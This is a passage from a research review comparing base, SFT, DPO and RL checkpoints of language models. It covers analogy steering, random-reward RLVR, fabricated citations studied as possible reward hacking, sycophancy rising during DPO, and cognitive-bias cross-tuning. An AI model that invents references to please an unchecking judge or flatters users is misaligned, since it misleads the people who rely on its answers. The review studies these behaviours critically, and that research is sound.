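Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, compared seven pairs to test whether instruction data in pretraining narrows the gap between base and tuned models. The behaviour studied was explaining things by analogy. Xu subtracted a model's average activations on requests for technical explanations from those on requests for analogies, then added the resulting direction to the activations while the model answered an ordinary question. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for its analogy, its fluency and how well it followed the instruction. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which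 is low if any rating is low.

| Pair | Base | Tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 2.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.53 |

According to Xu, Gemma 2's pretraining contained no instruction data, while Qwen2.5's contained a lot. Xu concludes that the direction for analogies exists in every base model but affects answers only to the extent that the model has seen instructions in training.

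The scores are weak evidence for that explanation. The Gemma 2 base models got about 1.2 out of 5 for following instructions in every condition. Even with perfect ratings for analogy and fluency, the harmonic mean of their three ratings could not have exceeded 2.43, which is less than any Qwen2.5 base model scored. A model that ignores the question can't do well on this measure, whether or not it can make analogies. Xu acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the ability to make analogies from the ability to follow instructions. The tuned Gemma 2 models also scored higher than the tuned Qwen2.5 models, which accounts for about a third of the difference between the two families' average gaps between base and tuned scores.

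Seven pairs from three developers also amount to only about three independent comparisons, and Google's and Alibaba's models differ in much besides instruction data. Llama 3.1 would be a useful intermediate case if Meta had disclosed using an intermediate amount of instruction data. But Xu lists its pretraining as free of such data, like Gemma 2's, and then reasons circularly, suggesting from its middling score that its training fell somewhere in between. A stronger test would train one base model with instruction data and one without, then give both the same post-training.

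The gaps still make it risky to generalize about tuning from a single family. On this measure, post-training adds an average of 2.2 points to Gemma 2 and 0.4 to Qwen2.5, and a researcher who studied only one of them could not tell how unusual that family was.

### Random rewards that helped only some models

A finding about reinforcement learning also failed to carry over from one lineage to another. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-Math-7B but assigned the rewards at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards brought little or no benefit to Llama and OLMo models.

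In theory, random rewards should not change a model, because when every answer has the same expected reward, the ideal RLHF solution is the original model. Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to a detail of the training algorithm that favours answers the model was already likely to give. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote computer code to work through problems, and its answers were more often correct when it did. Training made it write code more often. Other models did not have this habit or did not benefit from it.

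This result concerns RLVR, not preference training, but the two use many of the same methods. Someone who tested a new reward only on Qwen models could credit it with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced. Training the same model with random rewards is an easy way to check for this, and testing a second lineage shows whether the result depends on what Qwen had already learned.

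In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual model at the company Gnani.AI with GRPO, and its accuracy on a large set of mathematics problems rose by 34.8 points. The model put its final answer in the required box 55.2% of the time before this training and 91.6% of the time afterwards. Accuracy among the boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%, so boxing answers more often, a habit the model already had, accounts for about 95% of the gain. The researchers did not regrade the unboxed answers, so they can't say how many were right. A checkpoint that already boxed its answers would probably have gained far less from the same training.

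### A comparison that began from the wrong checkpoint

Raj and colleagues also made an error that outsiders could easily have missed. To measure what GRPO had changed, they first compared the trained model with an SFT checkpoint from the end of the previous pass through the data. GRPO had actually started from a later one, saved partway through the final pass. The correction changed their results as follows:

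| Benchmark | Change from the wrong checkpoint | Change from the true checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | +40.00 | +1.46 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.78 | +9.47 |
| CrossSum-Indic (summaries across languages) | −10.87 | +5.81 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | +2.26 | −0.12 |

The model scored 72.92% on AIME 2025 just before GRPO and 74.38% after it, so almost all of the apparent 40-point gain came from the additional SFT before GRPO. On other benchmarks, the error understated the effect of reinforcement learning, hiding a real gain on MMLU and making an improvement in summaries look like a loss. Correcting it reversed the direction of the change on three of the four benchmarks.

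The researchers had checked the baseline scores against another set of results, and nearly all the scores matched. They discovered the mistake only because the evaluation had recorded which model file it used. People outside a company rarely have such a record. If the weights of the possible starting points are public, outsiders can compare each set with the tuned model's weights, since the true starting point will usually be the closest. For a model available only through a company's interface, as text-davinci-002 was, they have to rely on the developer's documentation.

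## Fabricated citations followed through each stage of training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used stage checkpoints to find out when in training language models begin to invent references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at whatever the measure stands for. An answer with references looks well supported, and a judge who doesn't look them up can't tell fake ones from real ones. Training on such judgements could therefore teach a model to make references up. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

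### 900 questions, four prompts and twelve checkpoints

The questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine, with 100 of each of these types in each field:

- Known-real questions have well-known sources, such as Supreme Court opinions or papers with thousands of citations.
- Obscure-but-real questions have a genuine source that few other works cite, usually between 2 and 49.
- Unanswerable questions have no correct source, so any source a model offers is a fabrication.

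A model is unlikely to remember the source for an obscure-but-real question, and an unanswerable question has no source. If models invent references only because they can't recall real ones, they should do so about equally often on both types of question. Naboulsi expected the rates to differ if training rewards fabrication, and predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure-but-real questions as training went on.

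Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. The first was the question alone. The second also asked for at least two academic citations, and the third added to this that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources, because a longer answer has more room for unrequested citations.

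The twelve checkpoints are the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, and the Allen Institute pretrained OLMo 2 itself, so there are two pretrained lineages. Naboulsi also counts two post-training recipes, but both come from the Allen Institute and are closely related. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues say in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) that they built OLMo 2's tuned models on the Tülu 3 recipe. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the shared recipe includes the method for making preference data. GPT-4o scored answers from a pool of models for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average became the preferred answer, and one of the others became the rejected answer. If all three models change in the same way, the shared recipe could be the reason.

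The checkpoints gave 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Naboulsi checked the citations against five databases, then had a language model with web search examine the doubtful ones. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation, and an answer without citations counted as honest. In a blind check of 150 citations, this procedure caught 78% of the fakes, and 78% of the citations it marked as fake were fake. Naboulsi was the only person checking, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large differences between checkpoints.

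### Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the rise

The estimated share of fabricated answers to obscure-but-real questions rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones. These figures apply only to this type of question, though the abstract presents them as if they covered all questions.

The odds of fabrication are its probability divided by the probability of no fabrication. Compared with the base models, the odds were 10.0 times as high after SFT, 17.1 times after DPO and 17.0 times at the end. DPO therefore multiplied the odds by a further 1.7, and the last stage barely changed them. Naboulsi's main analysis treated the stages as equal steps and found that the odds rose by an average factor of 2.41 per stage, which hides the differences between stages.

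The table shows each model's results over all questions and prompts, in percent. The approximate figures in the third row are the second row divided by the first.

| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Answers that cite a source | 21.3 | 61.5 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| | Answers with a fake citation | 9.4 | 35.6 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| | Fakes among citing answers | 44 | 58 | 64 | 66 |
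| Tülu 3 70B | Answers that cite a source | 18.7 | 66.6 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| | Answers with a fake citation | 9.0 | 28.5 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| | Fakes among citing answers | 48 | 43 | 48 | 48 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Answers that cite a source | 5.3 | 54.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| | Answers with a fake citation | 3.3 | 34.1 | 49.4 | 48.9 |
| | Fakes among citing answers | 62 | 62 | 65 | 64 |

Fabrication rose by 43 points between the base and final versions of Tülu 3 8B, but the last step, RLVR, added less than two points. Someone with only those two versions might well have blamed reinforcement learning for the whole rise. The mistake is easy to make from Naboulsi's tables, which label the final stage "RLHF". In RLVR, Lambert and colleagues rewarded only correct mathematics answers and compliance with instructions that a program can check, such as the number of paragraphs. In the 70B model, the KL divergence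 from the starting point stayed well below 1 throughout this step, so the model hardly changed.

DPO, the preference step, added 12 to 16 points in each model, about a third of the total rise. Most of the rise had already happened by the end of SFT, as Naboulsi stresses, but some of that earlier rise may also come indirectly from preference training, because GPT-4o wrote many of the example answers in Tülu 3's SFT data.

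### Base models that rarely cite anything

Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final version. Since answers without citations count as honest, the base models' low fabrication rates mostly reflect how rarely they cite. Naboulsi also says that base models cite less often but no more accurately.

Among answers that cited something, the share with at least one fabricated citation was almost the same at the start and end of post-training for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 70B, but rose from 44% to 66% for Tülu 3 8B. In the first two models, post-training seems to have made citing more common without making the citations less trustworthy.

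That comparison is rough because OLMo 2's base model cited sources in only about 190 of its 3,600 answers, and those questions may have been unusually easy or difficult. Post-trained models also put more citations in each answer, so each answer has more chances to include a fabricated one. Still, a researcher should report how often each model cites sources before concluding that tuning made a model less honest.

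### The registered prediction failed

With each stage, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast on obscure-but-real questions as on known-real ones (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is not clear evidence that fabrication rose fastest on the obscure questions. The odds grew more slowly on unanswerable questions, possibly because fabrication was already common there and had less room to rise.

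This result was weaker evidence than Naboulsi had planned. The registered design had 23 checkpoints from six model families, but the budget covered only twelve from three. The smaller study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, compared with 97.5% for the full design. Naboulsi noticed the shortfall only after the prediction had failed, then chose three more checkpoints from the registered list: Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Before generating any new answers, Naboulsi committed to reporting the result, whatever it was.

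Because the rule fixed the stopping point in advance, a researcher couldn't keep adding checkpoints after a disappointing result until it improved, and the new result was further from the prediction. Fifteen checkpoints gave an 83% chance of detecting the expected effect, and the ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01. That is reasonable evidence against a rise concentrated on obscure sources. It doesn't rule out that training rewarded a general habit of citing, which would raise fabrication on every type of question.

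### Asking for citations

Naboulsi regards the comparison between prompts as the study's clearest result. Because the weights stay the same and only the prompt changes, any difference within a checkpoint comes from the prompt. These are the estimated shares of fabricated answers, in percent:

| Checkpoints | Bare question | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Original 3 base | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Original 9 post-trained | 34.2 | 73.7 |
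| All 4 base | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| All 11 post-trained | 35.2 | 74.9 |

Among the original twelve checkpoints, the request lowered fabrication in the base models by 8.3 points and raised it in the post-trained models by 39.5, a difference of 47.8 points. Longer answers can't explain the rise. When the prompt asked the post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources, about 45% of their answers contained a fabricated citation.

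To test whether the two groups respond differently, Naboulsi fitted a regression. Leaving out the terms for the other prompts, question type and field, it is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta_1A+\beta_2T+\beta_3AT+u_{\text{checkpoint}}+v_{\text{question}}$$

Here p is the probability of a fabricated answer. A is 1 if the prompt asks for citations, T is 1 if the checkpoint is post-trained, and each is 0 otherwise. The terms u and v let each checkpoint and each question have its own general level of fabrication. The interaction β₃ measures how much the effect of asking for citations differs between post-trained and base models. The estimated odds ratio, exp(β₃), was 101.6, with a 95% interval from 48.8 to 211.3.

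On known-real questions, the request multiplied a base model's odds of fabrication by 0.103 and a post-trained model's by 10.5, which gives the ratio of about 100.

Adding the three extra checkpoints lowered the odds ratio to 6.75. The effect on post-trained models barely changed, at 10.4, but the effect on base models rose from 0.103 to 1.54. The drop therefore came from the base models, although only one of the three added checkpoints was a base model.

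| Base model | Bare question | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% | −7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% | −22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.8% | 71.7% | +23.9 |

Qwen2.5-72B responded to the request as the post-trained models did, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. Instruction data in its pretraining is an obvious possible cause, but exposure to such data can't be the whole explanation. Walsh and colleagues' mid-training data for OLMo 2 also drew on 17 billion tokens of instruction data, yet that base model almost stopped fabricating when asked for citations. That data came from FLAN, a collection of traditional language tasks, so the kind of instructions may matter.

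The odds ratio fell fifteenfold, while the difference fell only from 47.8 to 41.5 percentage points. Odds ratios are very sensitive to small changes in probabilities near zero. When asked for citations, the three original base models produced only about 67 answers with a fabricated citation, nearly all of them from Llama 3.1 8B. A few dozen more such answers would have changed the ratio considerably but the percentages very little.

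### An interval that ignored lineage

The first estimate came from 42,845 answers, and the lower end of its interval was 48.8, far above the later figure of 6.75. The arithmetic was correct, but the interval measured uncertainty about the answers, not about the lineages.

The regression has a separate overall level of fabrication for each checkpoint but a single coefficient, β₁, for the effect of the request on every base model. The interval is narrow because thousands of answers are used to estimate that one shared effect. It shows roughly how much the estimate might change if the same checkpoints were asked new questions. It doesn't account for differences in the effect between base models, so using it to draw conclusions about base models in general is a form of pseudoreplication.

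Naboulsi acknowledges that this kind of regression understates uncertainty when effects vary between models, and so also fitted a version that lets the effect of the request vary. Its interval was much wider, from 62.9 to 1,191.8, but still excluded 6.75. The fit also had problems because three families are too few to estimate that much variation. All three original base models had moved down, so the data contained no sign that another might move up.

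A cruder calculation treats each base model as one case. The three original changes average −13.3 points. With only 2 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for that average runs from −34 to +7, so even the direction is uncertain. We should expect the change for a fourth base model to fall between −55 and +28, a range that includes Qwen's +23.9. Two of the three models are Llama 3.1 at different sizes. If we average those two and count two lineages, the interval for the average runs from −68 to +45, which is almost uninformative.

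These calculations assume a normal distribution, but they give a much better idea of how little can be inferred about a fourth base model from three. The revised odds ratio of 6.75 (interval 4.91 to 9.29) calls for the same caution, because it comes from four base models in three lineages, and a fifth that behaved like Qwen could change it again.

### What survived the extra checkpoints

The finding that held up best is that asking post-trained models for citations makes them fabricate more. The average rise was 39.5 points across nine post-trained checkpoints and 39.8 across eleven. These averages are close partly because they share nine checkpoints, but if the two new ones, from Meta and Alibaba, had shown no rise, the average would have dropped to about 32 points. They therefore probably responded much as the Allen Institute's models did, which extends the finding beyond one institute's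 training recipe. Naboulsi withdrew the claim that the request lowers fabrication in base models generally.

Much of the effect comes from the number of citations. When Naboulsi adjusted for how many citations an answer contained, the odds ratio of 6.75 shrank to 2.28. If each citation had an independent 40% chance of being fake, an answer with one citation would contain a fake 40% of the time and an answer with two 64% of the time. So a model that supplies more citations on request will include fakes in more of its answers, even if each citation is as reliable as before.

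The fabricated citations may still simply result from instruction following. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that follows "give at least two citations" without being able to look anything up will often invent them, even if training never rewarded fake citations. The prompt that asked for a long answer rules out length as the cause, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

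Naboulsi did show that a reward that counts citations without checking them could favour the behaviour. A simple model that scored answers only by surface features, such as the number of citations, rated the final OLMo 2 model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, close to chance. We don't know whether GPT-4o's ratings also rewarded unchecked citations when the Allen Institute built its preference data. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show the cause.

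### What newer staged releases make possible

Newer releases make that kind of experiment practical. Ettinger and colleagues published Olmo 3's data, checkpoints and training code, along with a set of RL-Zero models, which were trained with RLVR directly from the base model. Researchers could ask these models Naboulsi's questions to see whether reinforcement learning leads to invented references without prior SFT.

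Researchers can also trace a change to part of a stage's data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7B Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Half of the main DPO data pairs a large Qwen model's answers with a very small one's, and the other half relies on a GPT model's judgements. The researchers trained the SFT checkpoint on each half separately, and the Qwen pairs produced more sycophancy than the GPT-judged pairs.

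Stage checkpoints are less useful if a study leaves out the base model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well Olmo 3 distinguishes trustworthy from untrustworthy evidence after SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR. The model barely detected fabricated statistics at any stage, scoring between 0.02 and 0.06, where zero means no discrimination. The paper rightly concludes that preference training did not create this weakness. But without a score for the base model, we can't tell whether it came from SFT or pretraining.

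A stage checkpoint also comes from a single training run, often a selected one. Lambert and colleagues trained the 70B Tülu 3 SFT model three times with different random seeds. Its average benchmark score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, and they kept the best run. Small differences between stages may therefore be due to chance. *WildTrace* (2026) shows that outsiders can now repeat a stage, which would let them measure this variation. The study, which was about detecting training data, ran SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the 7B Olmo 3 model using the released datasets, and the DPO run used only eight GPUs.

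Staged model lines still come from few developers, and the Allen Institute made nine of the ten in *Answering in the User's Variety*. Releases by other developers would add more than another OLMo size would. One recent example is Instella-MoE, built on AMD hardware. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints for every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning, along with the data mixtures and code.

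A researcher could use Tülu 3's public data to test directly whether preference training encourages fake citations. They would remove every preference pair in which the preferred answer contains a fake citation, then repeat DPO from the same SFT checkpoint. A control run would remove an equal number of randomly chosen pairs instead. If fabrication rose less in the first run than in the control, the removed pairs were partly responsible. Lambert and colleagues' original DPO run for the 8B model took ten hours on eight GPUs, so the experiment would need fairly little compute.

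Explaining the larger rise during SFT would require a similar test on the example answers. Lambert and colleagues have already run such a test for safety. When they left the safety examples out of the 8B model's SFT data, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores hardly changed.

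## Cognitive biases when base models swap their tuning data

Checkpoints from each training stage show when a model changed, but not whether a different base model would have changed in the same way. Research on cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people, shows why this matters. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base and tuned models and concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF create or strengthen human-like biases. Two years later, three of the four researchers swapped the tuning data of two base models and concluded that the biases come mainly from pretraining.

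### The earlier claim

One of the biases they tested is the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. Given a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the larger prize. Given a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, they tend to take the certain money. The second choice is the first with both probabilities multiplied by four. If u is the value a person places on a sum of money, and nothing is worth zero, then

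$$0.20\,u(4000)>0.25\,u(3000)\quad\text{implies}\quad 0.80\,u(4000)>u(3000)$$

A consistent person who takes the $4,000 gamble in the first case should therefore take it in the second, however much they dislike risk.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. If all zint are thade and some thade are snaff, it doesn't follow that some zint are snaff. The same argument about diamonds, gems and transparent things is equally invalid, but people accept it more readily because they know that some diamonds are transparent.

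The researchers scored a model by how much more often it chose a target answer on questions designed to trigger the bias than on control questions. A model that chose the target on 90% of the trigger questions and 70% of the controls would score 0.20. Positive scores match the human bias. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the two scores use arguments with made-up words as controls. "Belief valid" measures how much more often a model accepts valid arguments when their conclusions are believable, and "belief invalid" measures how much more often it rejects invalid arguments when their conclusions are unbelievable.

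Most base models scored near zero, and most tuned models scored higher. The certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral 7B. It was 0.00 in davinci, 0.24 in text-davinci-002 and 0.67 in text-davinci-003, which the researchers took as evidence that RLHF amplifies bias further. In T5, an older Google model, it rose from 0.09 to 0.17, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The OpenAI comparison used the wrong base model, since text-davinci-002 came from code-davinci-002. The researchers did acknowledge that the two models might differ by more than instruction tuning, and that they couldn't isolate RLHF's effect without OpenAI's training details. They also used the probabilities of the possible answers to measure base models, but the generated text to measure tuned ones.

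A base model may also score near zero only because it doesn't understand the task. When the researchers gave the Mistral base model a few examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the tuned model's original level. The other base models' scores stayed low with such examples, so this explanation doesn't cover every case.

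### Two base models and two datasets

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) found that tuning affected OLMo-7B, an early model from the Allen Institute, differently. An asterisk marks a score that differs significantly from zero.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief valid | Belief invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, base | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OLMo, tuned | −0.13* | −0.32* | 0.53* |
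| T5, base | 0.09* | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, tuned | 0.17* | 0.50* | 0.39* |

Two of the three scores moved in opposite directions in the two pairs. The pairs can't show why, because they differ in both base model and tuning data. The Allen Institute tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations with an assistant, while Google tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.

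The researchers therefore fine-tuned each base model on each dataset, a design they call cross-tuning. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing twelve models. They measured 32 biases: the certainty effect, the belief valid score and 30 biases from an existing benchmark of management decisions. The anchoring test, for example, checks whether a model allocates more money or equipment to a project after a question that mentions 74%.

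These are the average belief valid scores:

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the base model shifts the score by about 0.3, and changing the data shifts it by no more than 0.03. All six OLMo models have negative scores and all six T5 models have positive ones. For this bias, the choice between these two datasets clearly doesn't explain the difference between the released models. Released pairs couldn't have shown this, because each developer had tuned its base model on only one of the two datasets.

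### Training the same model three times

The random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights, often mattered a great deal. When the researchers tuned OLMo on its original dataset, its certainty effect was −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16 with the three seeds. The average is 0.00, compared with −0.13 for the released model, so one of the two reversals that motivated the experiment disappeared when the tuning was repeated. Across both datasets, the certainty effect averaged −0.04 for OLMo and 0.09 for T5. A difference that large would arise from the seeds alone about 11% of the time.

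Some other biases varied even more. Status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in the same three OLMo models. In-group bias was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 in the three T5 models tuned on Flan. Overall accuracy on MMLU hardly changed between seeds, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed these differences.

Itzhak and colleagues argue that averaging over seeds recovers a stable pattern. The averages correlated moderately with the released models' scores, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. This leaves about two thirds to three quarters of the variance unexplained, some of which may come from differences in the training method. But for biases that vary this much between runs, a base–tuned comparison can't separate the effect of the recipe from chance.

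### Grouping by base model or by data

To compare all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked whether models with the same base lay closer together than models with the same tuning data. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Then

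$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score is the average of s over all models. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the grouping makes no difference.

| Scores compared | Grouped by base model | Grouped by tuning data | Grouped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, one score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| OLMo and T5, 6,000 separate scenarios | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
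| Llama 2 and Mistral, separate scenarios | 0.096 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base model gave a higher score than grouping them by tuning data every time. An algorithm that wasn't told the models' origin also separated the OLMo models from the T5 models, with two exceptions. But the groups overlap heavily. With one score per bias, models that share a base are only about 11% closer together than models that don't. When separate scenarios were compared, the tuning data also had a significant effect, about half as large as the base model's by this measure.

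In a rough split of the variance in the twelve models' published scores, about 20% lies between the two base models, 13% between the two datasets, and 11% in the interaction between base and data. The remaining 56% lies between seeds of the same base model and dataset. Seed noise alone would add about 7% to each of the first three shares, so the base model's real share is perhaps 13% and the data's 6%. The base model therefore mattered about twice as much as the data, but chance mattered more than either. Itzhak and colleagues' claim on their project page that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines" a model's pattern of biases is much too strong.

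More seeds would make these estimates more precise, but they wouldn't show how far the result generalizes to other base models and datasets. The experiment has only four combinations of base and data, which can be paired by shared base, by shared data, or diagonally, so that each pair shares neither. If the combinations differed only by chance, pairing by base would give the tightest pairs one time in three.

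The Llama 2 and Mistral results come from six public models that other groups had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of user-shared conversations. These results extend the pattern to two more base models, but one group tuned all three Mistral models and other groups tuned the Llama models, so differences between the groups' training methods could look like differences between base models. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a test that shuffles the labels could not reach significance at the 5% level.

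### What else differs between the base models

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data. OLMo is a decoder, which processes a prompt and its answer as one sequence and predicts each token from the ones before it. T5, the larger model, is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole prompt and another writes the answer. Subtracting each base model's score from its tuned model's score would cancel the effect of architecture if that effect were additive, but the researchers grouped the tuned models by their final scores. We therefore can't tell how much of the grouping comes from pretraining data and how much from architecture. The Llama 2 and Mistral result helps separate the two because both models are decoders.

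The tuning method also favoured the base model's influence over the data's. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which gave the data less opportunity to change the model. Their T5 models tuned on Flan averaged only 0.10 on belief valid, compared with 0.50 for Google's fully tuned version. The amount of training also differed, with about 700,000 examples for each OLMo run and a million for each T5 run, counting repeats.

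One way to remove the architecture problem is to pretrain several models of the same design on different data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each taking about 20,000 GPU-hours. They varied the amount of pretraining text about AI systems behaving well or badly, then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. They tested each model by having it choose between an acceptable and a harmful action for an AI assistant.

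Before tuning, the model with ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the model with extra stories of well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. After tuning, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the figures were 34% and 9%. Pretraining data alone can therefore cause differences that persist after tuning. But the model with extra stories of badly behaved AI chose the harmful action more often than the ordinary one before tuning, at 51%, and less often after it. The effect of the same tuning depended on the pretraining data, so we can't attribute a fixed share of the result to either.

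### Where the tuning data matters more

Whether the base model or the tuning data matters more also depends on the behaviour. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3 on two datasets, then asked the models about contested subjects such as immigration. A GPT model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Here the models took on the stance of their tuning data. WildChat consists of real conversations with chatbots, and 72% of its relevant answers are neutral. Tuning the smaller Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Tuning the same model on Alpaca, whose relevant answers are mostly supportive, raised that probability by only one point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15.

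This is consistent with the cross-tuning result. A model tuned on many answers about political subjects learns directly what stance to take. Flan and Tulu-2 probably contain few examples that teach a model to prefer a guaranteed $3,000, so the model's existing tendencies have more influence. Tulu-2 also includes samples of both Flan and ShareGPT, so the datasets in the cross-tuning study differ less than their names suggest.

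### Crossing base models with preference data

Cross-tuning involved no preference training, so its results apply only to SFT and can't show whether preference training has similar effects on different base models. The results may still cover much of what a tuned model does, since Google DeepMind found that SFT alone reproduced most of the safety-related behaviour of two released Gemini models.

To test that, researchers could take several base models with the same architecture and give them all the same SFT. Each SFT checkpoint would then go through preference training on each of several datasets, with repeated seeds. A control dataset would contain the same answers with the preferences assigned at random. The change from the SFT checkpoint for base model i, dataset j and seed k would be

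$$\Delta_{ijk}=\mu+B_i+P_j+(BP)_{ij}+e_{ijk}$$

Here μ is the average change, B the effect of the base model, P the effect of the preference data, and e the variation between seeds. Researchers can expect a dataset's effect on one base model to carry over to another if the interaction BP is small, but not if it is large.

Such an experiment would need many runs. In the OLMo and T5 study, the standard deviation between seeds was typically about 0.14. If preference training varied as much, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two datasets on one bias would require about nine runs per dataset. The same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 would require about 30 per dataset.

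*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a reinforcement learning study, came close to this number of repeats. It trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from pretraining and a later one from mid-training, 16 times on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 percentage points and the earlier one 0.6. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The gains depended on both the starting model and the answers, even though the architecture was the same throughout, but the rewards did not reflect preferences.

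The closest attempt with preference data is *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained two starting models, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from the Llama 3.1 family, on each of two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO. They asked each model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two well.

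Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did in every combination of preference data and training method. UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, made both models more informative than HH-RLHF, whose human judgements emphasize helpfulness and harmlessness. HH-RLHF led both to give more weight to kindness. But the data didn't make the two models converge, and the researchers suggest that the base model may matter more than either the data or the method.

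This evidence is limited because both starting models were already tuned releases. Differences between Qwen and Llama may therefore come from Alibaba's and Meta's earlier preference training rather than from pretraining. The error bars reflect three wordings of the test, not repeated training runs. In the PPO runs, all models shared one reward model, which was trained on parts of both datasets, so the two conditions differed less than intended.

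Using a separate reward model for each base would cause a different problem. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from tuned Llama and Gemma models on identical preference data. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma version to words about love and friendship. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped closing. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 judgements removed most of it, but a similar gap between Qwen and the other two remained even then. The same preference data can thus produce different rewards for different base models, so the crossing should include runs with both shared and separate reward models.

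Bhatia and colleagues avoided the problem of already tuned starting points by applying preference training to their own SFT models. They used the same two preference datasets as Murthy and colleagues, with PPO, DPO and a variant called SimPO. They found that stances generally changed little after SFT, with exceptions such as a 27-point rise in support on climate change with SimPO and UltraFeedback. They attribute the small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take nearly the same stance.

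## Training runs in which only the preference step changes

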